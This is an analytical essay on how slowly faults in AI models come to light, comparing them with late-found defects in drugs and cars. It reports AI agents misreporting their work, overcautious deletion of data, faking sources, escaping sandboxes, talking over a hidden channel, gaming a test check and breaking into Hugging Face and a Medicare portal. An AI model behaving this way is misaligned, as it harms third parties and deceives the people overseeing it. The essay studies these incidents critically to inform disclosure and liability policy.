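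Users noticed that GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins more often. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the habit became widely known only in late April 2026, when OpenAI published a prompt for its coding tool instructing GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins. One "little goblin" in an answer doesn't look like a fault, so a user would have to count the mentions over many answers to see a pattern.

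Harm to vulnerable users can take even longer to find. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had died by 14 February 2026, probably of severe seizures. *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026) reports that her parents sued OpenAI in late October, alleging that ChatGPT coached her to come off her seizure medication quickly and encouraged her not to tell her doctor. If so, she was following advice given in a private conversation that other users could not see.

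GPT-4o had faults of both kinds. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version within days but kept the model available for much longer. By the time OpenAI retired it, the model had been linked to at least 13 lawsuits, according to Felesteen's *إنهاء سلوك "المجاملة المفرطة".. خطوة لإعادة ضبط "تشات جي بي تي*.

### When the discovery is in dispute

People can publicly recognize a fault and still misunderstand it. In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work. The most detailed complaint came from Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) sets out his timeline.

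Keeper wanted its software to keep all of members' preferences about looks, except any that made the results less accurate. On 20 October, Claude's helper agents set aside ethnicity and skin tone, and two days later an agent deleted the skin-tone preferences. On 19 November, Claude drafted a message telling a manager that every preference was included. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences.

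Kozloski announced this on 27 November, after asking a Google model to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which was practically a leading question. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything and attributed such behaviour to overcaution. He said Claude can stick too rigidly to rules it has made up itself on long tasks. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* also quotes Drew Breunig, a company founder, who objected that asking a chatbot about its own behaviour proves nothing because it will nearly always apologise.

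People had some reason to suspect Anthropic, which admits that it lowered the quality of answers about AI research for two days after launching Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) describes these limits as undisclosed and reports that Anthropic removed them in June. Keeper can check its own code for the missing preferences, but establishing the motive is much harder.

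### What separates fast from slow

The last of the ten cases is Grok Bot, an assistant that connects to a user's other applications. A company complained on 4 November 2026 that Grok Bot was running checks in the background without permission and didn't stop when told to. A switch to turn the checks off appeared eight days later. The public heard about it only on 17 November, according to El Badil's *رئيس تحرير* (2026), the only source for this case.

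| Fault | Reached users | First known report | Public recognition | Acknowledgement or fix | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna: more factual errors | 29 Oct 2026 | 29 Oct, by OpenAI | 29 Oct | Acknowledged 29 Oct | None | Infobae |
| Grok: nonsense answers | Unknown | 19 Aug 2026 | By 22 Aug | None from xAI | At least 3 days | Сизов |
| GPT-4o: flattery | 24 Apr 2025 | By 27 Apr | About 28 Apr | Rollback began 28 Apr | 4 days | OpenAI |
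| GPT-5.6 Sol: deleted files | 9 July 2026 | 10 July | By 15 July | Explained 16 July | 6 days | AI Incident Database |
| Grok Bot: background checks | Unknown | 4 Nov 2026 | 17 Nov | Switch added 12 Nov | At least 13 days | El Badil |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | Unknown | 14 Apr | Fixed 10 Apr | 19 days | Anthropic |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 Aug 2025 | Early Aug | By 9 Sept | Fix began 4 Sept | 5 weeks | Anthropic |
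| Claude at Keeper: deleted preferences (disputed) | 20–22 Oct 2026 | 27 Nov | 27 Nov | Anthropic denies sabotage | 5 weeks | Freedom Bunker |
| ChatGPT: goblins | Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | Late Apr 2026 | Explained 29 Apr | About 5 months | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT: advice to stop medication (alleged) | Before 14 Feb 2026 | Late Oct 2026 | Late Oct 2026 | Lawsuit filed | Over 8 months | Cara |

Frequency alone doesn't explain how quickly users found these problems. The file deletions were extremely rare, while the misrouting affected one request in 125 from the start and still took users five weeks to find. Users can notice a rare fault if it is obvious in a single answer. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, for example, traces complaints about Codex switching languages mid-sentence to a bug that affected fewer than one session in 400.

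How quickly users find a problem also depends on whether they dislike the behaviour. Nobody wants to lose files, but someone who hopes to stop taking a medicine may be glad to hear that she can. She then has no reason to complain, and people usually learn of the fault only when someone else sees the harm.

Other people are more likely to believe a complaint if they can reproduce the problem. With GPT-4o, anyone could type in a bad idea and see whether the model praised it. One of the Claude bugs of 2025 was harder to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Grok's nonsense was so obvious that a screenshot was enough to convince people, even though TechCrunch couldn't reproduce it.

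Most of the quicker discoveries also involved a sudden change, so users could compare the new behaviour with the old. Landes's *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* reports a study of 54,861 Reddit posts in which the share of negative posts in ChatGPT communities rose from 20% to 33% after major changes to the model. Some of those users may just have missed a familiar personality. But when a flaw has been in a model since its release, users have no earlier version to compare it with.

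A buyer can use these points to judge how long users would take to find a problem with the property she cares about. For example, if a coding assistant occasionally leaves a security hole, the code still runs, the programmer is happy with it, and another user who asks for something similar may get safe code. We expect this fault to take much longer to find than most of the faults in the table.

### The problems missing from the table

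The median of the ten lags is about two weeks. This isn't a reliable estimate of how long users typically take to find a fault, because the table includes only problems that somebody has found and so leaves out those that take longest to find.

Suppose problems take five years to find on average, and people watch each model for one year before moving on to the next. Suppose also that the lags are exponential, which means that an undiscovered problem is equally likely to come to light on any day. If m is the true average lag and T is how long people watch, the share of problems they find is

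1 − e^(−T/m) = 1 − e^(−0.2) = 18%

The other 82% are still unfound at the end of the year. The average lag among the problems they do find is

m − T × e^(−T/m) / (1 − e^(−T/m)) = 5 − 0.819/0.181 = 0.48 years

or about 5.8 months. Someone who had only the list of discovered problems would see an average of less than six months, when the true average is five years.

| True average lag | Average lag of the problems found in a year | Still unfound after a year |
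|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8 months | 2% |
| 1 year | 5.0 months | 37% |
| 5 years | 5.8 months | 82% |
| 50 years | 6.0 months | 98% |

Under these assumptions, the observed average cannot exceed six months, however well hidden the problems are, so it provides very little evidence about whether the true average is five years or 50. Distinguishing between those two at the pilot's 80% power and 5% significance level would take roughly 2,900 discovered problems.

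The timing of the discoveries is more informative. If the true average time to find a problem were three months, users would find about seven times as many problems in the first half of the year as in the second. If it were five years, they would find only about 11% more in the first half. A steady rate of discovery is therefore a sign that many problems remain. A sharp fall is weaker evidence that few remain, because users may have found all the easy problems and none of the hard ones, or stopped looking because a newer model had come out.

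The table also covers developers unevenly. Eight of its ten cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, which have many users and have published detailed accounts of their own mistakes. A developer that fixes problems without writing about them would hardly appear in it, so the table doesn't show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have more faults than others.

Measuring how long users take to find problems properly requires knowing about the problems they never found. A developer could plant harmless quirks in a model, then record how long users took to report each one and which ones nobody reported. The goblin quirk was an accidental version of this experiment. It was common enough for OpenAI to measure within weeks, but most people heard about it only about five months later, when OpenAI published an instruction telling the model to stop.

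## Separate hidden properties from harms that fall on others

Most of the faults in that table annoyed or harmed the people using the model, which gave them a reason to complain. When a model harms somebody else, its user may not notice or may not care. So if years of use haven't revealed a property, it may be hard to detect, or the people who could have detected it may have had no reason to look.

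### The pay-to-avoid test

Suppose the buyer learned the truth about a property for nothing. Would she pay to avoid it?

If a buyer would have chosen a different model had she known everything about this one, she lacks information, and cheaper checks or published test results can help her. If she would still have chosen it, the model is causing an external harm, which falls on people who neither bought nor used it, and better information for buyers won't fix that.

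For example, a market research firm uses an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser) to collect statistics. About ten times a year, the agent gets stuck and floods a free public website with requests. Each incident costs the website's owner $500 in staff time and servers, and the firm $5 in delays. An agent that doesn't do this is available for an extra $1,000 a year. Switching would prevent $5,050 of harm a year, but only $50 of that falls on the firm, so even a fully informed firm keeps the agent it has.

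The test often gives an amount rather than a yes or no, because some buyers care about other people, or about dolphins. The tuna shopper may pay a few cents more for tuna caught without harming dolphins, and a label she trusts then helps both her and the dolphins. But she probably won't pay enough extra to match the harm, and shoppers who don't care will buy the cheaper can.

Whether people can see a property and whom it harms are separate questions, which gives four combinations:

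| | Harm to the buyer | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files | Grok made sexual pictures of real people without their consent |
| Hidden | OpenAI's models hid mistakes from users | Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests |

Customers can largely deal with the file deletions themselves. The OECD records that Sol also deleted entire operational databases, and people notice when they lose a database, complain and consider switching.

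Buyers would presumably also pay to avoid a model that hides its mistakes, but they first have to find out that it does. In September 2026, OpenAI included such models in a set of reports on its own models' misconduct, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes another case, from October 2025, in which OpenAI was testing how well a model cited public data. The model couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting site and tried to cite that. A user who checked only whether the source existed would not have noticed the problem.

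### Grok's pictures

In early January 2026, users of the social network X posted photographs of women and asked Grok to remove the women's clothes. Grok published many of the altered pictures in public replies, so this behavior was not hidden.

The women in the photographs hadn't bought anything. The users who asked for the pictures got what they wanted, and a fuller description of what Grok would do might have attracted more such users. One of xAI's first responses was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures, but people who paid for the feature to make them were unlikely to punish xAI for offering it.

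The pressure came from governments and regulators. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British communications regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. Some customers may have left in disgust, with the same motive as the tuna shopper.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

In a standard emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds, and nobody steers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in its September 2015 notice of violation that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these readings matched the test, the software ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it turned them down, so the cars emitted more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

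The first affected cars went on sale in the United States in 2008. The first good evidence came in 2014, from West Virginia University researchers who drove three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work. Both Volkswagens in the study emitted far more on the road than the standard allowed. Regulators then questioned the company for more than a year. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that didn't work. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

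It took about six years to find the evidence and seven for the public to hear of the device. By then Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. With that many cars in use, drivers' pooled experience would have revealed almost any fault they could notice and disliked, but this one didn't affect how the cars drove. Other people breathed the exhaust, and running the emissions controls in full would have used some extra fuel and added some wear to the owner's car. Measuring the emissions took equipment and skill that cost far more than most owners would have paid for the result.

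Some owners did care about emissions and had bought the cars because Volkswagen advertised them as "clean diesel." These buyers had a missing-information problem as well. The cars lost resale value when the cheating became public, so even owners who didn't care about air pollution were worse off.

### The wiki, Hugging Face and Medicare

In 2026, OpenAI's agents caused trouble on other people's computers at least three times. OpenAI was running the agents itself each time, so there was no buyer to apply the test to.

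The first was on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that agents made roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names. The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to pass each other answers. They also shared ways to escape their sandboxes and tried to predict the next questions.

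The first post appeared on 24 May. Willison gives 2 June as the day a human moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam. On 16 June the activity exploded, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. When the moderator kept deleting pages, the agents made backups. Visitors from OpenAI's own network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, puts the whole episode at roughly two months.)

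The public learned of the episode on 4 September, when Reuters and a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective published their findings. OpenAI officials had by then known for weeks, according to a later Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). OpenAI said it had regarded the episode as a research matter, similar to misconduct it had already described in its publications, rather than a security incident.

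The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, was much more serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The model was taking a security test in which agents had to break into software to retrieve a secret code. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, 93% were among those 198.

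The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left each other messages in an internal system for distributing software packages and used flaws in that system to reach the internet. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages this way, 700 of which took part in the attack. On 11 July, the agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

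Most of the agents already had the secret code by then. They had read online that the test also checked whether an agent had found the code by the intended method, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed.

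OpenAI names the agents' persistence as one of the main causes. Buyers like persistence, within limits. A customer whose agent keeps trying until it finds the answer gets good service, and she might pay extra for it without asking where the agent looked.

The third case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one agency, then hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files.

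OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The harm appears to have been small. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

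| Incident | Who noticed first | How long it took | Could a customer have noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSEwiki | A volunteer moderator, who took it for spam | 9 days; 103 days until the public knew | Only by chance, as a visitor to the wiki |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, apart from early signs inside OpenAI | At most 5 days; 10 days until the public knew whose agents they were | No |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in its own records | At most 54 days; 83 days until it told the government | No |

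Customers wouldn't have learned of these incidents by using the products either. OpenAI says the Hugging Face events didn't affect its customers' data or how its products worked. People choosing a model could learn of the incidents only by reading news about the developer.

### How external harms come to light

When a model fails its user, the user's reaction can help reveal the failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search users' responses for unknown kinds of failure. This method won't work well for harms that fall on others. A user who asked for a figure on medical spending would probably thank the agent for finding it, even if the agent had broken into a government website to get it.

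Victims notice some harms but often can't tell who or what caused them. In May 2026, Wikidata's query service, which lets people search the structured data behind Wikipedia, had a partial outage. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the service, later investigated whether OpenAI's agents had been on its sites. In October it announced that the agents had sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service, which may have contributed to the outage, and millions of requests to its other systems. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) adds that agents also edited the settings of a citation tool, apparently to fetch data from other sites through it. Wikimedia found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems, but the traffic and the investigation both cost it money and took up staff time.

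Wikimedia could see an outage within minutes but took about five months to find a likely contributor. It might not have looked for one if the earlier incidents hadn't been in the news.

Outside researchers are better able to connect such traces. Two of the Nightingale researchers found the wiki posts in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Their evidence was circumstantial but strong. About half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

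Once the first findings were published, other people knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites over the following week, and Fortune (2026) reports that agents had posted messages and shared data on several of them. External harms may therefore be discovered in bursts, long after they happened. The volunteers could find only what agents had left in public, so they wouldn't have found the Medicare breach, where the agent left its traces on a government server.

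Only the developer's own records revealed the Medicare breach, and they are probably the best source for most harms of this kind. They show what the agent did on every site it visited, even if nobody there noticed. But the developer has to search them and then tell someone, and the wiki shows that months can pass between the two. NDTV notes that OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages.

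### What OpenAI promises to report

OpenAI introduced a formal, voluntary process for reporting such behaviour on 16 September 2026, twelve days after the wiki story broke. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, it promises to track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, which roughly means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI published six reports with the framework on behaviour it said it had observed in the previous six months, although the citation case dates from October 2025.

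Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then decide whether to make it public, and put it on one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure: within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation: within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, such as those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party: no fixed date.

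This is better than having no process. Employees now have somewhere to report a case like the wiki, and OpenAI says it will publish some reports before it fully understands what happened. It also plans to develop more objective criteria with regulators, outside researchers and other developers. But the promise is weakest for external harms, because cases involving third parties tend to go on the track without a deadline. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on that track.

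Announcing a flaw before the victim has repaired it would help attackers, which justifies some delay in telling the public but not in telling the victim. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the agency at least 29 days after recording the breach.

Critics object mainly that the framework is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't have covered these events, and that expanding them would be a more durable solution. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but didn't say when. But TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that such reports go to the authorities, not the public, and that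 a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the law's categories.

Outside investigators don't fully solve the problem if the developer sets the terms of their access. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face break-in, but it limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days in its offices. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. METR published embarrassing findings and credited OpenAI with sharing more data than the minimum, but it couldn't report on anything outside the limits OpenAI had set.

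The critics seem right that a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether to report harm it has done to others. The pay-to-avoid test also suggests that informing customers alone would do little about external harm. Disclosure is more useful to victims, who can repair the damage and ask for compensation, and to lawmakers and regulators, who can make the harm expensive for the company that causes it.

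### When the buyer is liable

The market research firm ignored the website's losses because it didn't have to pay for them. If the law made it pay, some of the harm would become its own. Let b be what an incident costs the buyer directly, e what it costs other people, and d the chance that someone traces the incident to her and makes her pay for it. With n incidents a year, her expected annual loss is

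n × (b + d × e)

The firm's loss is 10 × ($5 + d × $500). If nobody can trace the traffic, the loss is $50 and the firm keeps its agent. If the website's owner traces one incident in ten, the loss is $550, still less than the $1,000 that the better agent costs. The firm switches once the owner can trace more than 19% of incidents.

A liability law may therefore do little if victims can't identify the agents. Help Net Security reports that Wikimedia's product chief, Selena Deckelmann, asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for non-profit websites to recognize as theirs. That would let the websites block unwelcome agents and also raise d. If site owners could identify only the developer, they would still need its help to find out which customer had sent the agent.

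Liability gives the firm a reason to care whether its agent has the property, but doesn't help it find out. The harm moves from "others" to "the buyer" in the two-by-two table, but the property may well stay hidden. The firm sees a correct statistic and has to read the agent's logs to learn how the agent got it. A firm that doesn't expect to pay for the harm has little reason to read them. A liable firm might check a sample, limit the sites the agent can visit, or insist on a contract in which the developer pays for such incidents. For that firm, the property could then become an experience attribute, since the logs would eventually show it.

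The developer should arguably bear at least part of the cost of the harm, because it can often prevent the harm more cheaply than its customers can, by retraining the model once for everyone. In the wiki, Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, only OpenAI could have borne that cost, because no customer had sent the agents there.

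## Compare with products whose defects took years to appear

The longest lag among the ten model faults was a little over eight months. Makers of drugs, cars and building materials have sold products for years, sometimes generations, before anyone established what was wrong with the products. Use alone rarely exposed these defects. Somebody usually had to compare two groups, dismantle a part or review old records.

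| Product | In use from | Defect publicly recognised | Lag | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (mesothelioma) | Late 1800s | 1960 | Over 60 years | The disease takes decades to develop |
| DES | 1938 | 1971 | 33 years | The harm appeared in the next generation |
| Takata airbag inflators | 2000 | 2008; true cause in 2014 | 8 years; 14 for the cause | The product became dangerous as it aged |
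| General Motors ignition switch | 2002 | 2014 | About 11 years | Nobody put the known signs together |
| Rofecoxib (Vioxx) | 1999 | 2004 | 5 years | The harm looked like ordinary illness |

### Harm that takes decades to develop

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed from 1938 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. An estimated 2 to 4 million pregnant women took it or a similar drug, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a medical case report. About one in 750 of the daughters exposed in the womb developed a rare vaginal cancer, usually between the ages of 15 and 31, so a mother could have a healthy baby and be grateful for the drug years before the cancer appeared.

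*Vaginal Adenocarcinoma*, a review, describes the first cases. Between 1966 and 1969, one Boston hospital treated seven women aged 15 to 22 for this cancer. Vaginal cancer mostly affects women over 50, so seven young patients were alarming, but the cases alone didn't show the cause. Arthur Herbst and his colleagues added an eighth patient, matched each of the eight with four women born at about the same time in the same hospital, and asked all the mothers about their pregnancies. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken the drug DES, and none of the other 32 had. If the drug had been irrelevant, the chance that the one mother in a group of five who took it was the patient's would have been 1 in 5. The chance of this happening in all seven groups with a DES user would have been about 1 in 78,000.

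Herbst published the result in 1971. The United States stopped the drug's use in pregnancy that year, and researchers in Boston set up a registry to collect more cases, as *A Rare Case of Clear Cell Cervical Carcinoma to a Woman* mentions. Researchers took much longer to learn the full extent of the harm. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) cites a 2017 review of 420 cases that found a small second peak at age 42. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) were still comparing women born between 1947 and 1971 with women born earlier, using cancer registries covering the whole US population.

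The harm from asbestos took even longer to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, typically appears 20 to 50 years after a person first breathes in the fibres. In 1960, the pathologist Chris Wagner and two colleagues described 33 patients from South Africa and found a probable exposure to blue asbestos for all but one. Some had never worked with asbestos and had only lived near the mines, so their harm was external as well as hidden.

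### Harm that looks like ordinary illness

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. In a trial published in 2000, people who took it had more heart attacks than people who took an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it.

A later trial tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel by comparing patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. It found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year with the drug and 0.78 without it. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

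A doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib would therefore have seen one or two of these events in a year, instead of about one. Telling the two rates apart takes about 3,400 patients in each group, followed for a year, according to the formula for comparing two error rates. The trial had slightly more than 3,000 patient-years in each group. In Boston, seven cases were enough to start an investigation, because young women almost never get that cancer.

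Insecure code resembles the heart attacks more than the cancer. Human programmers leave security holes too, so a hole in a company's website doesn't suggest that the model caused it.

### How often drugs bring late surprises

These five cases are famous because they went badly, so they don't show how common late discoveries are. Data on drugs come closer to a base rate. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, reports that about a third of new treatments approved in the United States between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The review also cites an older study that estimated a 20% chance that a drug would get such a warning or leave the market within 25 years. Half of the new warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

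*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That share is higher partly because the count includes milder steps. Thirty-three drugs got new warnings or precautions, but only six got boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons.

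Like the lags in the table of model faults, these delays leave out problems that nobody has found yet. But the regulator knows how many drugs it approved, so researchers can calculate the share with known problems. Nobody has a comparable total for language models. A drug also usually stays in use long enough for a warning after two or seven years to help later patients, while a language model could be out of use by then.

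### A product that becomes dangerous as it ages

An airbag inflator burns a solid propellant to fill the bag with gas. In 2000, the Japanese company Takata began making inflators with a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. Some of them later burst when the airbag went off and threw pieces of metal at the people in the car. By May 2016, ruptures had killed 10 people and injured more than 100, according to NHTSA's *May 2016 Takata Recall Expansion* (2016). (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the United States.)

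Takata's *Report of TK Holdings Inc. Pursuant to Paragraph 33.a* (2016), which the company's lawyers wrote for the regulator, describes the investigation. After an inflator burst in Switzerland in 2003, Takata decided that the inflator probably held too much propellant and was an anomaly. The company learned of a second rupture in 2005 but had only a few pictures of it, and tentatively called that an anomaly too. Three more ruptures followed in 2007. From 2008, carmakers recalled one set of cars after another, each time on the theory that something had gone wrong in the factory, such as a press squeezing the propellant too lightly or workers leaving propellant out in damp air over weekends.

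Until August 2013, the driver-side recalls covered every known driver-side rupture. That month, an inflator outside their range burst in Florida. By May 2014, Takata suspected that years of heat and humidity were the cause. A technical summary published by NHTSA describes moisture seeping into the inflator over about a decade and slowly changing the propellant until it passes a threshold and burns too fast. NHTSA estimates that this takes six to nine years in the hottest, most humid states and 15 to 20 in the coolest.

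Takata's tests before sale could not have predicted this, because the carmakers' specifications didn't reproduce long exposure to heat and humidity. Takata admits that its reports to customers in 2000 left out or altered some failed tests, though it says those failures had a different cause. The Senate Commerce Committee found that the regulator, NHTSA, looked only at the scope and timing of two recalls in its first inquiry, in 2009 and 2010, and didn't open an investigation of the airbags until June 2014.

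An explanation can fit all known failures and still be wrong. A developer that retrains a model on the prompts users complained about may leave the underlying defect in place, as Takata did when it recalled airbags one batch at a time.

Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016), written by an aerospace company for a coalition that wanted independent tests, found that a rupture required three things together: this propellant without a drying agent, years of high-temperature cycles in the presence of moisture, and an assembly that let moisture in. The risk varied widely by location and car model. Among inflators returned from one car model in Florida, 45 of 544 from Miami-Dade County failed when tested (8.3%), against 3 of 192 from Duval County in the north (1.6%). One version of an inflator failed 188 times in 6,452 tests when taken from one car model, but never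 in 9,264 tests when taken from another. Differences in the inflators' ages may explain part of that gap. Still, owners of the first car could have learned very little about their own risk from the inflator's excellent record in the second.

### Signs that nobody put together

General Motors (GM) first sold the Saturn Ion, a small car, in 2002. Its ignition switch turned too easily, so a knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of the "run" position. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags switched off.

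Drivers noticed the stalling almost at once. GM told the press in 2005 that it could happen but wasn't a safety concern. Valukas (2014), who led an investigation for GM's board, says in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that the engineers looking into the stalls in 2004 and 2005 didn't realise that stalling disabled the airbags. GM admitted in its 2015 agreement with the Department of Justice that some employees had understood by 2001 that the airbags would lose power.

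In 2007, a police officer and a team from Indiana University were the first to blame the ignition switch, after two teenagers died in a Chevrolet Cobalt that had the same switch. GM announced the recall in February 2014. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) reports that GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims by June 2015.

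The delay was partly due to the engineer responsible for the switch, who approved a stiffer version in April 2006 without changing the part number. Investigators later saw that cars from the 2008 model year onwards didn't have the problem, but couldn't understand why, because the records showed the same switch. In 2012, engineers went to a salvage yard and measured how little force the old switches needed, still unaware of the change. In 2013, an expert working for a crash victim's family took switches apart and compared them, and the family's lawyer confronted the engineer who had approved the change with X-rays. A provider that updates a model without changing its name creates the same confusion for anyone trying to work out when a fault began.

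GM also left the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin to its dealers to avoid attracting the regulator's attention. A dealer who searched for that word, which a customer would naturally use, wouldn't have found the bulletin.

### What made the defects knowable

Many of these discoveries depended on evidence people had kept for other reasons. Language model developers already have some similar evidence, and it is in better condition than the car industry's was.

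| What helped | Where it mattered | Does it exist for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| A registry of cases | DES | Partly: incident databases exist, but they rely heavily on news reports and don't follow groups of users over time |
| A comparison group | DES, rofecoxib | Yes, for developers: they can give two versions to similar users, though they seldom run or publish long comparisons |
| Preserved samples | Takata, GM | Yes, if someone keeps the weights; outsiders can keep only published ones |
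| A record of the moment of failure | GM | Partly: developers and firms hold logs, often for a limited time and behind privacy rules |
| Compulsory reporting | Drugs, cars | Partly: the European Union requires reports of serious incidents for the most powerful models, while OpenAI's scheme is voluntary |

A record of a failure is useful only if the failure doesn't stop or erase it. The Cobalt's crash recorder logged whether the ignition switch was on, which helped link the switch to the airbags. The Ion's recorder stopped when the car lost power, so it captured no data in crashes where the switch had cut the power. An agent that deletes a user's files could likewise delete its own log.

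Compulsory reporting worked poorly in the GM case. American carmakers must send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries and complaints, and the agency had data on the switch from 2003. In June 2007, GM gave it a state trooper's report that named the switch as a possible cause of an airbag failure. Two staff members reviewed the report, but neither noted the link. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the rules sorted problems into only 24 codes, although an average car may have over 15,000 components. Some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" instead of "fire", and one left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury. The agency received about 330 complaints a day from the public and set aside around 90% after a quick first look.

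A reporting duty for models would need categories narrow enough to separate, for example, invented sources from insecure code, and staff who understand the reports. Otherwise, the regulator may have decisive evidence of a defect but file it in a catch-all category. Every report should also include the exact model version.

### How the law treats the delay

A victim can't sue over a defect until she knows about it, but a manufacturer can't keep evidence forever. The law usually compromises by setting a short time limit that starts when the victim finds out, and a longer one that bars a lawsuit even if she hasn't.

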